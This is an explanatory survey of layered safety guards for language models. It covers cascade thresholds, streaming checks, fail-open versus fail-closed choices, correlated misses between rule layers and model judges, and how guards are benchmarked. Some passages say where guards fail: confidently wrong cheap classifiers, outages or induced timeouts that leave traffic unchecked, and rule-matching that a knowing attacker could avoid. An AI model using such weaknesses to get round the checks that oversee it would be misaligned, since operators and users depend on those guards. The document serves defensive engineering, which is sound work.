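Among harmful items, the first guard allows a fraction *a* and escalates a fraction *e* to the second guard, which misses a fraction *m* of those. Among harmless items, the first guard blocks a fraction *b* and escalates a fraction *g* to the second guard, which wrongly blocks a fraction *f* of those. The operator has to measure *m* and *f* on escalated items, because these are ambiguous and the second guard will probably do worse on them than on a general test.

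Blocking at the first stage avoids a second check on obvious cases. But nothing can then correct the first guard's false alarms above t₂, so t₂ has to be high.

### Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built a two-threshold cascade to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores every request, and a prompted Gemini model classifies those that score between the two thresholds.

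The researchers tried two ways of setting the thresholds. In the simpler one, they escalated everything that scored within a fixed distance of the probe's usual threshold. The margin is the same above and below the threshold, even though the researchers weight mistaken blocks on ordinary traffic more heavily than misses.

The better method sets the two thresholds separately, using labelled examples kept out of the probe's training. It starts with the judge handling every request, then hands requests back to the probe from both ends of the score range, allowing the lowest-scoring and blocking the highest-scoring. At each step, it chooses the end that adds less error per judge call avoided. Because the choices at one end do not affect those at the other, the method quickly finds how much error the operator must accept for each number of judge calls.

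Handing a request back to the probe sometimes reduces the error, because the probe can be right where the judge is wrong. In tests, the chosen probe blocked 6.7% of harmless security questions, while the Flash judge blocked 14.1%. However, the probe missed 26.3% of harmful multi-turn conversations, while the judge missed 13.5%. Escalating more cases is therefore not always safer, and past a certain point it raised the cascade's error.

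With Flash as the judge, the best setting escalated about 8% of requests according to the paper's main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. That cost is hard to reconcile with 8%, since judging 8% of equally long requests would cost about a twelfth as much as judging them all. The two figures probably describe different settings.

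The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04% and the probe alone 2.64%, and the error bars for most settings of the cascade overlapped. Most of the uncertainty came from the probe, whose results varied with the random starting point used in training. The researchers also plotted the error of different settings on the test data, which may make the best one look slightly better than it is. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one parameter.

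Flash did better as a judge than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers counted Pro's reasoning text as free.

### When the cheap guard is confidently wrong

A two-threshold cascade can correct a lightweight first guard's errors only when that guard's score falls between the thresholds. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested a pipeline called GuardChain in which errors often fell outside this range. GuardChain runs a rule layer, then a word-frequency classifier on an ordinary processor, then Mamba-130M, a small language model on a graphics processor. Each stage can block, allow or escalate, and it escalates when its score is between 0.35 and 0.65.

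The researchers chose this design partly because a word-frequency classifier and Mamba made different mistakes. On prompts from familiar sources, only 23% of their errors overlapped. However, a cascade can benefit from this only if the first classifier's scores show which of its verdicts need checking.

The table compares the full chain with its parts. The familiar test had 5,924 prompts from the same sources as the training data. The unfamiliar test had 3,196 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, from sources held out of the word-frequency classifier's training.

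| Set-up | Familiar: F1 | Unfamiliar: harmful prompts caught | Unfamiliar: harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier alone | 0.968 | 26% | 3% |
| Rules and classifier | 0.909 | 28% | 3% |
| Full chain | 0.911 | 40% | 7% |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 98% | 42% |

On familiar prompts, the full chain did worse than its middle stage alone. The most likely cause is the rule layer, which made the final decision on 18% of the prompts, so no better guard checked them. Only 1.9% of the prompts reached Mamba, too few to make up for the loss in performance.

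Without Mamba, the chain missed 2,307 (72%) of the unfamiliar harmful prompts. Majhi and colleagues attribute this to what they call confident miscalibration, meaning that the classifier had learned nothing about the new vocabulary and so gave many harmful prompts low scores instead of uncertain ones. They say all 2,307 bypassed the escalation band, but Mamba recovered 397 of them, so at least those must have reached it. Most of the other 1,910 probably did not.

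Mamba's 98% calls for some caution, because the model also blocked 42 of the 100 harmless prompts and may have been trained on the sources that were new to the word-frequency classifier. The paper describes a single training run for Mamba and does not clearly separate the two sets of sources. Training on those sources made a large difference for another model in the study, whose F1 on the same test was 0.795 without them and 0.997 with them.

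Widening the band helps a little. When Majhi and colleagues increased it from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of the threshold, F1 rose from 0.478 to 0.573 on the unfamiliar prompts and barely changed on familiar ones. But a band wide enough to include the most confident mistakes would send nearly everything to Mamba. The same width also doesn't suit every task. In a toxicity test, the classifier's best threshold was 0.15, so the band covered every score from 0 to 0.30 and the chain escalated 99.5% of items.

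To find harmful requests that the low-compute guard confidently allowed, an operator needs to send a random sample of the requests it allowed to the high-compute guard or to human reviewers, because these misses don't appear among the escalated cases.

### When a cascade is slower

Chen's COGNIT-Guard has two stages and a single confidence threshold. A word-frequency classifier labels a request safe or unsafe if it gives that label a probability of at least 0.70. Otherwise, the request goes to a neural model with 322 million parameters, which runs on a specialised AI chip and makes the decision. Chen chose the threshold using separate labelled examples, with an extra penalty for false alarms and a limit on the average delay.

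In a live test of 130 requests, the classifier settled 123 and escalated 7 to the neural model. The cascade made one error and raised no false alarms, but it took 41.6 milliseconds on average, while the neural model alone takes 21.8. The classifier was meant to be fast, but it took 38.9 milliseconds because it had to split up the text and compare it with stored examples. An escalated request took 89.5 milliseconds, including 28.8 to pass it between the two stages.

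A cascade is faster than the costly guard alone only if:

t_cheap + e × (t_transfer + t_costly) < t_costly

where e is now the share of all requests that the cascade escalates. COGNIT-Guard would fail this test even if it escalated nothing. GuardChain was also slower than its last stage alone, at 32.8 milliseconds against 24.3 on familiar prompts. Such cascades can still be worthwhile if specialised chips are scarce or expensive. Majhi and colleagues estimate the cost of GuardChain at $3.58 per million requests on the unfamiliar prompts, compared with $6.80 for sending everything to Mamba.

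Chen's live test produced no false alarms, but it included only 48 harmless requests, too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. In a larger test on stored data, the same threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. At that rate, a guard would raise no false alarms on 48 harmless requests about 29% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.80 in the larger test removed the false alarms but increased the share of escalated requests from 8% to 34%.

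### Order and delay

When guards run one after another, their delays add up, but when they run at the same time, the user waits only for the slowest. Red Hat's simplest pattern check took about 6 milliseconds and its classifier about 90. With a judge that takes 400 milliseconds, the three would take about 496 milliseconds in sequence and 400 in parallel.

Under an any-block rule, running the least compute-intensive guard first saves little compute. A block ends the sequence early, but almost all traffic is harmless and has to pass every guard. Order matters much more in a cascade, where the common verdict, "allow", ends the process. Running a cascade's guards in parallel would remove the saving, because the compute-intensive guard would then process all traffic.

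NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* recommends running guards in parallel when they are independent, share no state, and spend much of their time waiting for outside services. A related option in NVIDIA's *guardrails configuration*, called speculative generation, runs the input check while the protected model writes its answer. This wastes some computation when the check blocks a request, which is rare. An agent should not use its tools during this time, because an action such as deleting a file may be hard to undo if the check then blocks the request.

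The order of the components can also change the verdict if one of them alters the text. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) describes a pipeline that checks the user's question, adds background information from a database, generates an answer and checks that answer for invented facts. If it finds any, another model tries to correct them instead of blocking the answer. The input guard reads the question before the background information is added, so it cannot catch anything harmful in that information. The correcting model fixes only about 81% of the invented facts, so an operator would be wise to check the corrected answer again.

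### Checking an answer as it appears

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so many pipelines check the output in chunks instead of waiting for the whole answer. According to *output rail streaming*, NVIDIA's software by default sends each chunk to the user before the guards check it. The answer starts quickly, but if a guard flags a chunk, the user has already received it and the stream ends with an error. With the other setting, the guards check each chunk first, so the user never receives blocked text but waits longer for the first words.

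Chunks usually overlap so that the guard can read across the boundary between them. The number of guard calls is:

calls = (answer length − overlap) / (chunk size − overlap), rounded up

This matches the examples in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*. A 1,024-token answer takes 5 calls with 256-token chunks and a 64-token overlap, or 11 calls with 128-token chunks and a 32-token overlap. Smaller chunks limit how much harmful text can appear before the guard blocks it, but they give the guard less context and more chances to raise a false alarm. If each call has a 0.1% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, 11 calls give a 1.1% chance of interrupting a harmless answer.

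A probe can update its score after every token instead of working in chunks. Kramár and colleagues show how to do this for a probe whose score is a weighted average over all the tokens so far. The program keeps two running totals, one of the weighted values and one of the weights, and divides the first by the second, so it never has to reread earlier text. Their tests covered only requests, though, not answers in progress.

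### When a guard does not answer

The operator has to decide in advance what the pipeline does if a guard crashes, loses its connection or takes too long. The pipeline can either fail open, which lets the item through, or fail closed, which stops it.

Suppose a guard fails at random to return a result for one request in a thousand. If the pipeline fails closed, it refuses about 1,000 harmless requests in a million, as many as a guard with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would block by mistake. If it fails open and 100 of the million are harmful, it lets through about one unchecked harmful request for every ten million requests. On these figures, failing open looks sensible for ordinary chat.

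But failures are rarely random. If a guard fails open, an hour-long outage leaves every request in that hour unchecked, and anyone who can cause timeouts can switch the guard off. Failing closed is therefore safer when a single miss could be very serious or when an agent's action is hard to undo. An agent can often wait and try again, so stopping it briefly does little harm.

The choice between failing open and failing closed has more extreme consequences in a cascade. In the earlier example, the first guard escalated 5% of harmless requests. If the second guard goes down, a pipeline that fails closed refuses about 50,000 harmless requests in a million, while one that fails open blocks nothing. A reasonable compromise is to prepare a stricter threshold at which the first guard can block requests on its own until the second returns.

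An outage can also change a voting rule without anyone noticing. If one of three guards in a majority vote stops responding and the pipeline still requires two flags, the rule becomes all-must-agree for the remaining two and misses more than before. If the pipeline requires only one flag, the rule becomes any-block and produces more false alarms.

The pipeline should record "no answer" as a separate result and never as "safe". Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem when they used an automated search to find requests that would get past their probe. The search sometimes produced requests that crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. They changed the scoring to count it as a failure.

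## Does a second guard multiply the protection?

Under an any-block rule, where either guard can block a request, two guards that each miss 10% of harmful requests should together miss 1%, if their errors are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but the combined failure rate would stay at 10% if they always failed on the same occasions.

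Dung and Mai discuss ways of making the model itself safe, but the same arithmetic applies to guards. Real guards usually fall between the two extremes. In a test on 560 harmful agent actions, the number that a rule layer and a judge both missed was about what you get by multiplying their miss rates. The number that two judges both missed was almost five times as high.

### How correlation changes the product

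For two guards tested on the same harmful items, the joint miss rate is exactly:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. To measure ρ, a tester scores each guard on every item, with 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. ρ is zero if a miss by one guard gives no information about whether the other will miss, positive if it means the other is more likely to miss, and negative if it means the other is less likely to. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation, so it needs no assumption about how the guards work.

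| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate, two guards that each miss 10% | Joint miss rate, two guards that each miss 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A small correlation between two guards' mistakes raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the guards are better. A correlation of 0.1 slightly less than doubles the rate for the weaker guards, but raises it elevenfold for the guards that miss only 1%.

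A guard can also be useless when its correlation with another guard is only moderate. If one guard misses 5% of harmful items and another misses 20%, ρ cannot exceed 0.46. It reaches that value when the weaker guard misses everything the better one misses, and so adds no protection. Yang therefore reports both the raw correlation for each pair and its share of the highest value possible for that pair.

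With three or more guards, correlations between pairs are no longer enough to determine how many harmful items get past all of them. If three guards each miss 10% of harmful items and every pair misses 1% together, all three correlations are zero, and multiplying the miss rates predicts that 0.1% will get past all three. But the actual share could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, depending on how many of the items missed by one pair are also missed by the third guard. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that, in general, pairwise measurements cannot determine the combined risk of three or more stages.

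Li also proves that correlated errors help when one failure is enough to spoil the result, because failures that coincide spoil fewer cases than failures that are spread out. Overlapping misses therefore help a pipeline with an all-must-agree rule, and overlapping false alarms help one with an any-block rule. In Yang's data, a rule layer and a DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, 6 of them on the same actions. An any-block rule would have blocked 28 harmless actions, compared with about 33 if the false alarms had been independent.

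### A cause that all the guards share

Sometimes a single event defeats every guard at once. A server that runs all of them might go down while the pipeline is set to fail open, or none of them might have learned a language that a new group of users speaks. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for layered safeguards, calculates how much such events can cost. Let γ be the largest share of harmful items that a common cause could affect, and suppose the guards fail independently on the rest. Then:

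joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is now the guard's miss rate when the common cause is absent. Since 1 − γ is nearly 1, the joint miss rate is at most about γ plus the product of the separate miss rates.

If three guards each miss 10% and γ is 0.5%, the product of their miss rates is 0.1%, but an operator can promise only that the joint miss rate is at most 0.6%. A fourth guard of the same quality would lower that limit to 0.51%, and adding more could never bring it below 0.5%. An operator who needs 0.2% has to reduce the common-cause failures themselves. Eslamimehr recommends doing this with guards that differ in vendor, training data and the kind of input they read.

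This limit assumes that every guard misses everything the common cause affects, which is pessimistic, and that the guards fail independently the rest of the time, which is optimistic. If an operator knows nothing about how the failures are related, the only safe limit is the miss rate of the best single guard, which is 10% here. With the same three guards, an operator can promise a miss rate of at most 10%, 0.6% or 0.1%, depending on what they can show about shared failures.

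Such a common cause would be hard to spot by testing guards in pairs. If it made all three guards miss the same 0.5% of harmful items, the correlation between any two guards' misses would be only about 0.04.

Nuclear engineers faced this problem long before anyone built guards for language models. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling it to a 1975 reactor safety study. By 1989 the industry had a manual of methods, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* by Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues. A standard shortcut is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose causes also disable its backup. If each of two safety valves fails once in 1,000 demands and the beta factor is 5%, common causes alone disable both valves about once in 20,000 demands. If the valves failed independently, both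 would fail together once in a million demands.

### What happened when programmers worked separately

A second copy of a program gives no protection against its bugs, because both copies contain them. Some engineers therefore asked separate teams to write the same program and had the versions vote on each result, assuming that the teams' mistakes would be independent.

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. The students worked alone, and the researchers ran every program on one million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9%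 of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Several of the students had made the same mistakes. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults affected two or more programs, and the shared faults that the researchers had examined occurred in programs from different universities. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless, and their results covered one small program. But they argued that reliability calculations must allow for shared errors, and that systems on which lives depend should not use the method until there was more evidence.

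Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that, in the experiment, groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Results varied widely, though, and some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs.

Their review also explains why programs by people who never spoke to each other fail together. In a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985, the difficulty of an input is the chance that a newly written program will fail on it. For two programs written independently:

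joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so multiplying the guards' miss rates almost always underestimates how often both miss. For example, suppose a tenth of harmful requests are difficult, and two guards each miss 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each guard then misses 10% overall, so multiplication predicts that both will miss 1% of harmful requests. But even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss 3.25%, mostly because they often miss the same difficult requests.

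Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for the other. Suppose the two guards still miss 5% of most requests and 55% of a difficult tenth, but each finds a different tenth difficult. Both guards then miss only 0.75% of requests, which is less than if their misses were independent. A rule layer and a judge work so differently that they might come close to this.

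### A test on 1,119 agent actions

Yang compared a rule layer and four judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions. Of these, 560 were harmful, 379 were harmless, and 180 called for a warning. Yang left the warning cases out of both error rates. The actions came from three sets. The first 300 came from the rule layer's own benchmark, which the developers had used to tune the rules. Another 630 came from later tests by the same team, which had added rules when a test exposed a gap. The last 189 covered subjects that the default rules were not designed for, such as cloud services, databases and software supply chains.

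The rule layer matches the text of an action against 174 patterns. The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, although an older version answered some of the Opus calls. Yang hid the human-written descriptions of the actions from the judges because these often named the threat.

No adversary adapted the actions to get past the guards. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, so the results apply to these sets of actions and not to a determined attacker.

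| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint misses predicted by multiplication | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (about 8 of 560) | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku judge and Opus judge | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (about 6 of 560) | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus missed 59 harmful actions. The rule layer missed 7 of those, or 12%, which is close to its miss rate on harmful actions in general. Haiku, the other judge, missed 29 of them, or 49%, which is nearly five times its overall miss rate of 10.5% on harmful actions.

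The correlation formula gives about −0.02 for the rule layer and Opus and 0.43 for the two judges. The other pairs followed the same pattern. Correlations between the rule layer and a judge ranged from −0.04 to 0.04, and none was statistically significant. Correlations between two judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.60, and all six were significant. These figures count an escalation to a person as a catch, but the pattern is the same when it counts as a miss. The pattern also held when Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, even though some judges' miss rates changed considerably.

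### How many independent guards is a pair worth?

Yang turns a joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". The idea is to ask how many independent guards would have let through the same share of harmful items. If n independent guards each miss a share g, the share that gets past all of them is:

joint miss rate = gⁿ

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

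Real guards have different miss rates, so Yang uses their geometric mean for g. For two guards, that is √(p₁p₂).

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of 560 harmful actions, so g is 0.1054 and its logarithm is −2.25. Their joint miss rate was 0.0518, whose logarithm is −2.96. Dividing the second logarithm by the first gives an n of 1.32, so the two judges protect about as well as 1.3 independent ones. For the rule layer and Opus, g is 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, so n is 2.06. This is slightly above 2 because the pair shared slightly fewer misses than expected by chance.

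Two judges together gave as much protection as 1.21 to 1.57 independent guards, depending on the pair, and the rule layer with one judge gave as much as 1.80 to 2.13. A third judge added little, since Haiku, Sonnet and Opus together matched only 1.47 independent guards. The ranges for the two kinds of pair do not overlap, but some of the underlying confidence intervals do, especially for pairs with only a few joint misses.

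The lowest possible value of n is 1 only when the guards have equal miss rates. If one guard misses 10% and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses, the second guard adds no protection, but n is still 1.54. Yang therefore gives the minimum beside each result. For the rule layer and Opus, the minimum is 1.06, so their value of 2.06 is evidence that they make separate mistakes.

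### Accuracy and independence are not enough

Developers usually report a guard's accuracy when it works alone. To test whether this predicts what a guard adds, Yang took three judges, found the harmful actions that all three had missed, and counted how many of these a further guard caught. The last column below adds up the results for all four ways of choosing three judges from four, so one action can count more than once. An escalation counts as a miss here.

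| Guard added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Extra catches, four trios combined |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The three Claude judges, for example, together missed 32 harmful actions. Adding GPT-5.5 caught 13 of them, while adding the rule layer caught 28, even though the rule layer missed more than GPT-5.5 when each was tested alone (13.9% against 9.8%).

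The extra cloud rules show most clearly that an operator cannot judge an upgrade by the guard's own miss rate. They cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20% but added no protection to the pipeline as a whole. Almost all the actions they newly caught were in the cloud set, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. This result comes from a single rule pack and fewer than twenty newly caught actions, so it does not show that extra rules are always redundant.

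Independence alone does not make a guard useful. A guard that blocked each request at random with 50% probability would be independent of every other guard and would halve the pipeline's misses, but it would also block half of all harmless requests.

The rule layer had a milder form of this problem. It missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of the two sets its developers had used to improve it, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in the cloud set. Even a fully independent guard that misses 53% lets through about half of what its partner misses. If a judge misses 10% of harmful actions, adding such a guard would lower the joint miss rate to 5.3%. Adding a second judge that also misses 10% would lower it slightly further, to 4.9%, even if the two judges' misses had a correlation of 0.43.

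Yang's results fit this arithmetic. In the set of 630 actions, every pairing of the rule layer with a judge beat every pair of judges when escalations counted as misses. In the cloud set, only one of the twelve comparisons favoured the rule layer. An operator choosing a new guard therefore needs to run it on the same harmful items as the existing guards, keep the verdict on each item, and count how many of the pipeline's current misses it catches. The test items also need to come from the area where the operator most needs help.

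### Do judges from different companies make different mistakes?

Using a second judge from another company only slightly reduced shared errors when Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on 431 harmful actions from two of the three sets. Its misses had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with those of the GPT and Claude judges. Pairing it with one of those judges was equivalent to having between 1.31 and 1.43 independent guards, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. Pairing it with the rule layer was equivalent to having 1.84.

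Similar results come from tasks that have nothing to do with safety. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli measured the average correlation between the models' errors and converted it into a number of effective votes:

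effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2 effective votes. As the number of judges grows, the result approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a thousand such judges would be worth no more than 2.6 votes. Effective votes describe how much information a panel of voters contains, while Yang's equivalent layers describe how often every guard misses the same item.

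On Kohli's main test, the majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. For a pipeline that blocks when any guard flags an item, it matters more how often all the judges are wrong together. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independence would predict fewer than one. Some of these judgments may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed.

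*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found some benefit from mixing model families. Among 21 combinations of models and prompts, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. If two guards that each miss 10% had those correlations, their joint miss rate would be 5.8% within a family and 4.1% between families. Choosing the second guard from a different family would be worth doing, but the joint miss rate would still be far above the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The whole panel was worth about 2.6 effective votes, although, unlike Kohli's panel, it outperformed every one of its members.

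Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. It also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one benchmark and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The 99.87% figure does not transfer directly to guards. A guard that can only block or allow has just one way to be wrong about an item, so two such guards always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and the relevant measure is how often they err on the same items.

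Faulty tests can make models look more alike than they are. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and they sometimes agreed on an answer because the question was flawed. Faulty labels could also have a large effect on tests of guards. Two independent guards that each miss 10% of harmful items would both miss about 1% of them. If 1% of the items labelled harmful are really harmless and both guards rightly allow them, the measured joint miss rate would roughly double, to about 2%.

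The design of a test can also make errors correlate. Li studied a system in which one stage classifies network traffic and another identifies the type of attack. When the label from the first stage determined which answers were possible at the second, the two stages' errors had a correlation of almost 1. When the labels were defined separately, the correlation fell to between 0 and 0.78.

A language model produced the original labels for Yang's cloud set. A person then relabelled every action without seeing them, and the final set excludes the 31 of 224 actions on which the two disagreed. Labelling errors are therefore less likely to explain the overlap between the judges on this set, but the set also lacks the ambiguous actions that a real guard would face.

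### Hard cases or a shared weakness?

Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard for almost any guard to catch, or because language models share a weakness. An operator would like to know which, because a different kind of guard should help with a shared weakness but may do little for an action that is hard for almost any guard.

Yang scored the difficulty of each action by the share of other guards that missed it, then checked how much of the judges' overlap in misses remained among actions of similar difficulty. Difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the extra joint misses, depending on which other guards supplied the score and whether an escalation counted as a miss. It accounted for less when the score included the rule layer, because that layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for judges.

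Other researchers disagree just as widely about how much of the overlap in errors comes from shared difficulty. Li compared errors between stages that used the same model, stages that used different models, and stages whose results had been shuffled, and concluded that the overlap came from shared difficulty rather than anything inside a particular model. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Kohli counted an item as difficult if human annotators disagreed about it, and the items people disagree about aren't necessarily the ones models get wrong.

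Yang also tested whether disguised commands fool language models in general. If they do, they should get past two judges at once more often than plainly written commands of similar difficulty, but they did so less often. The narrower version of this test had at most three cases where both judges missed a disguised command, so it rules out only a strong effect.

Shared difficulty mattered more on a set of commands from another research team. All the guards did badly on this set. The rule layer missed 77% of 558 risky commands, and the three Claude judges missed between 60% and 73%. The misses of the rule layer and a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence, and shared difficulty explained most of the overlap. The near-perfect multiplication in Yang's main results may therefore depend on guards that can handle most of the cases.

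Even in the main results, a correlation near zero does not prove independence. Yang set a standard for proving it before collecting the final data. A judge's odds of missing an action that the rule layer also missed had to be between half and twice its odds of missing one that the rule layer caught. No pair met this standard. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with a ratio between these odds of anywhere from 0.31 to 10. A looser standard, a correlation below 0.30, was useless because a pair of judges with clearly related errors also met it.

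A test with 560 harmful actions could easily miss the common cause described earlier. That cause produced a correlation of about 0.04, and in a test of this size, chance alone typically shifts the measured correlation by that much in either direction. The cause affected only 0.5% of harmful items, but it raised the limit for three guards from 0.1% to 0.6%.

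## How is a guard tested on its own?

To test a guard on its own, an operator sends it requests and responses that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and compares its verdicts with the labels. The protected model does not run during the test. An output guard is given stored responses that a model wrote earlier, so every guard in the test classifies the same text.

This isolates the guard's own errors but doesn't show how the protected model would have responded. If a guard misses a harmful request, the test counts a miss even if the model would have refused it. The test also gives a guard full credit for blocking requests that would have failed anyway, as a probe did on Llama 2 in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. Refusals need a separate test, such as the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still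 answering harmless ones.

A guard test needs harmless items as much as harmful ones. Red Hat illustrates this with a one-line program that blocks everything and so scores 100% on a test with only harmful prompts. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which compared 14 guards on 79,331 samples, treats recall as the critical measure and found a best recall of 84%. To choose a guard, an operator also needs the false-alarm rate that came with that recall.

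The same problem can arise earlier, when developers choose a threshold. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) left every threshold at 0.5 because its tuning examples were all harmful. Tuning on those examples would have lowered the thresholds to catch more harm, with no penalty for the extra false alarms.

### A comparison on 7,232 prompts

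In 2026, Artificial Analysis compared specialist guards, hosted moderation services and two general models on three public test sets. It partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards it compared, but says it did the analysis independently.

| Test set | Published | Prompts used | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 2024 | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written requests, labelled for harm |
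| ToxicChat | 2023 | 5,083 | Real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 2023 | 450 | 250 safe prompts with words common in unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts |

XSTest tests for guards that react to words instead of meaning. Such a guard might block a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

The headline score is the unweighted average of a guard's F1 scores on the three sets. This keeps ToxicChat, which has 70% of the prompts, from dominating the result, but one XSTest prompt then counts roughly eleven times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. The separate F1 scores are also hard to compare because the sets contain different shares of harmful items. A guard with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate on both sets would score 0.83 on ToxicChat and 0.94 on XSTest.

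The instructions varied between guards. Some, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, read each prompt in their built-in format. Others needed a template from the vendor's documentation. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, which accept one from the operator. It also gave the two general models a short instruction to act as classifiers, and treats their results as exploratory.

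The wording of a guard's instructions can greatly affect its accuracy. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried seven prompt templates on five guards. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by about one percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A guard's poor score with an unfamiliar policy may therefore be due as much to the policy as to the guard.

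The policies Artificial Analysis wrote also differ from one another. gpt-oss-safeguard's has definitions and six examples, while ShieldGemma's is two sentences long and covers more than the four harms Google built the guard to detect. Granite Guardian's policy lists attempts to get around safeguards as a reason to block, and gpt-oss-safeguard's does not. An operator with a narrower and more carefully tested policy could get quite different results from any of these guards.

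Artificial Analysis measured delay separately, on 150 prompts from each set. It sent one request at a time, after 20 uncounted warm-up requests. This gives a fair comparison between guards on the same hardware, but does not measure the delay users would experience on a busy service. OpenAI's moderation service is harder to compare, because Artificial Analysis timed it through OpenAI's interface and timed the other guards on the machines that ran them.

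The comparison leaves out answers, long conversations and agents' actions, and Artificial Analysis names the last two as priorities for future tests.

GuardBench, introduced in 2024, is broader. Its 40 datasets include answers as well as requests, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's four best guards scored 85% or 86%, while the NVIDIA and Meta guards in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%. IBM had trained its guards only on English, so the result suggests that some of what they learned carries over to other languages. But GuardBench also ranks guards by average F1, and an operator with a strict limit on false alarms needs a different measure.

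### Comparing guards at the same false-alarm rate

Suppose guard A catches 90% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and guard B catches 65% with a rate of 0.1%. On a test where 7% of items are harmful, A has an F1 of 0.83 and B has 0.78. In a million live requests, 100 of them harmful, A would catch 25 more harmful requests than B and wrongly block about 19,000 more harmless ones. If the operator allows a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, A is unusable at this setting.

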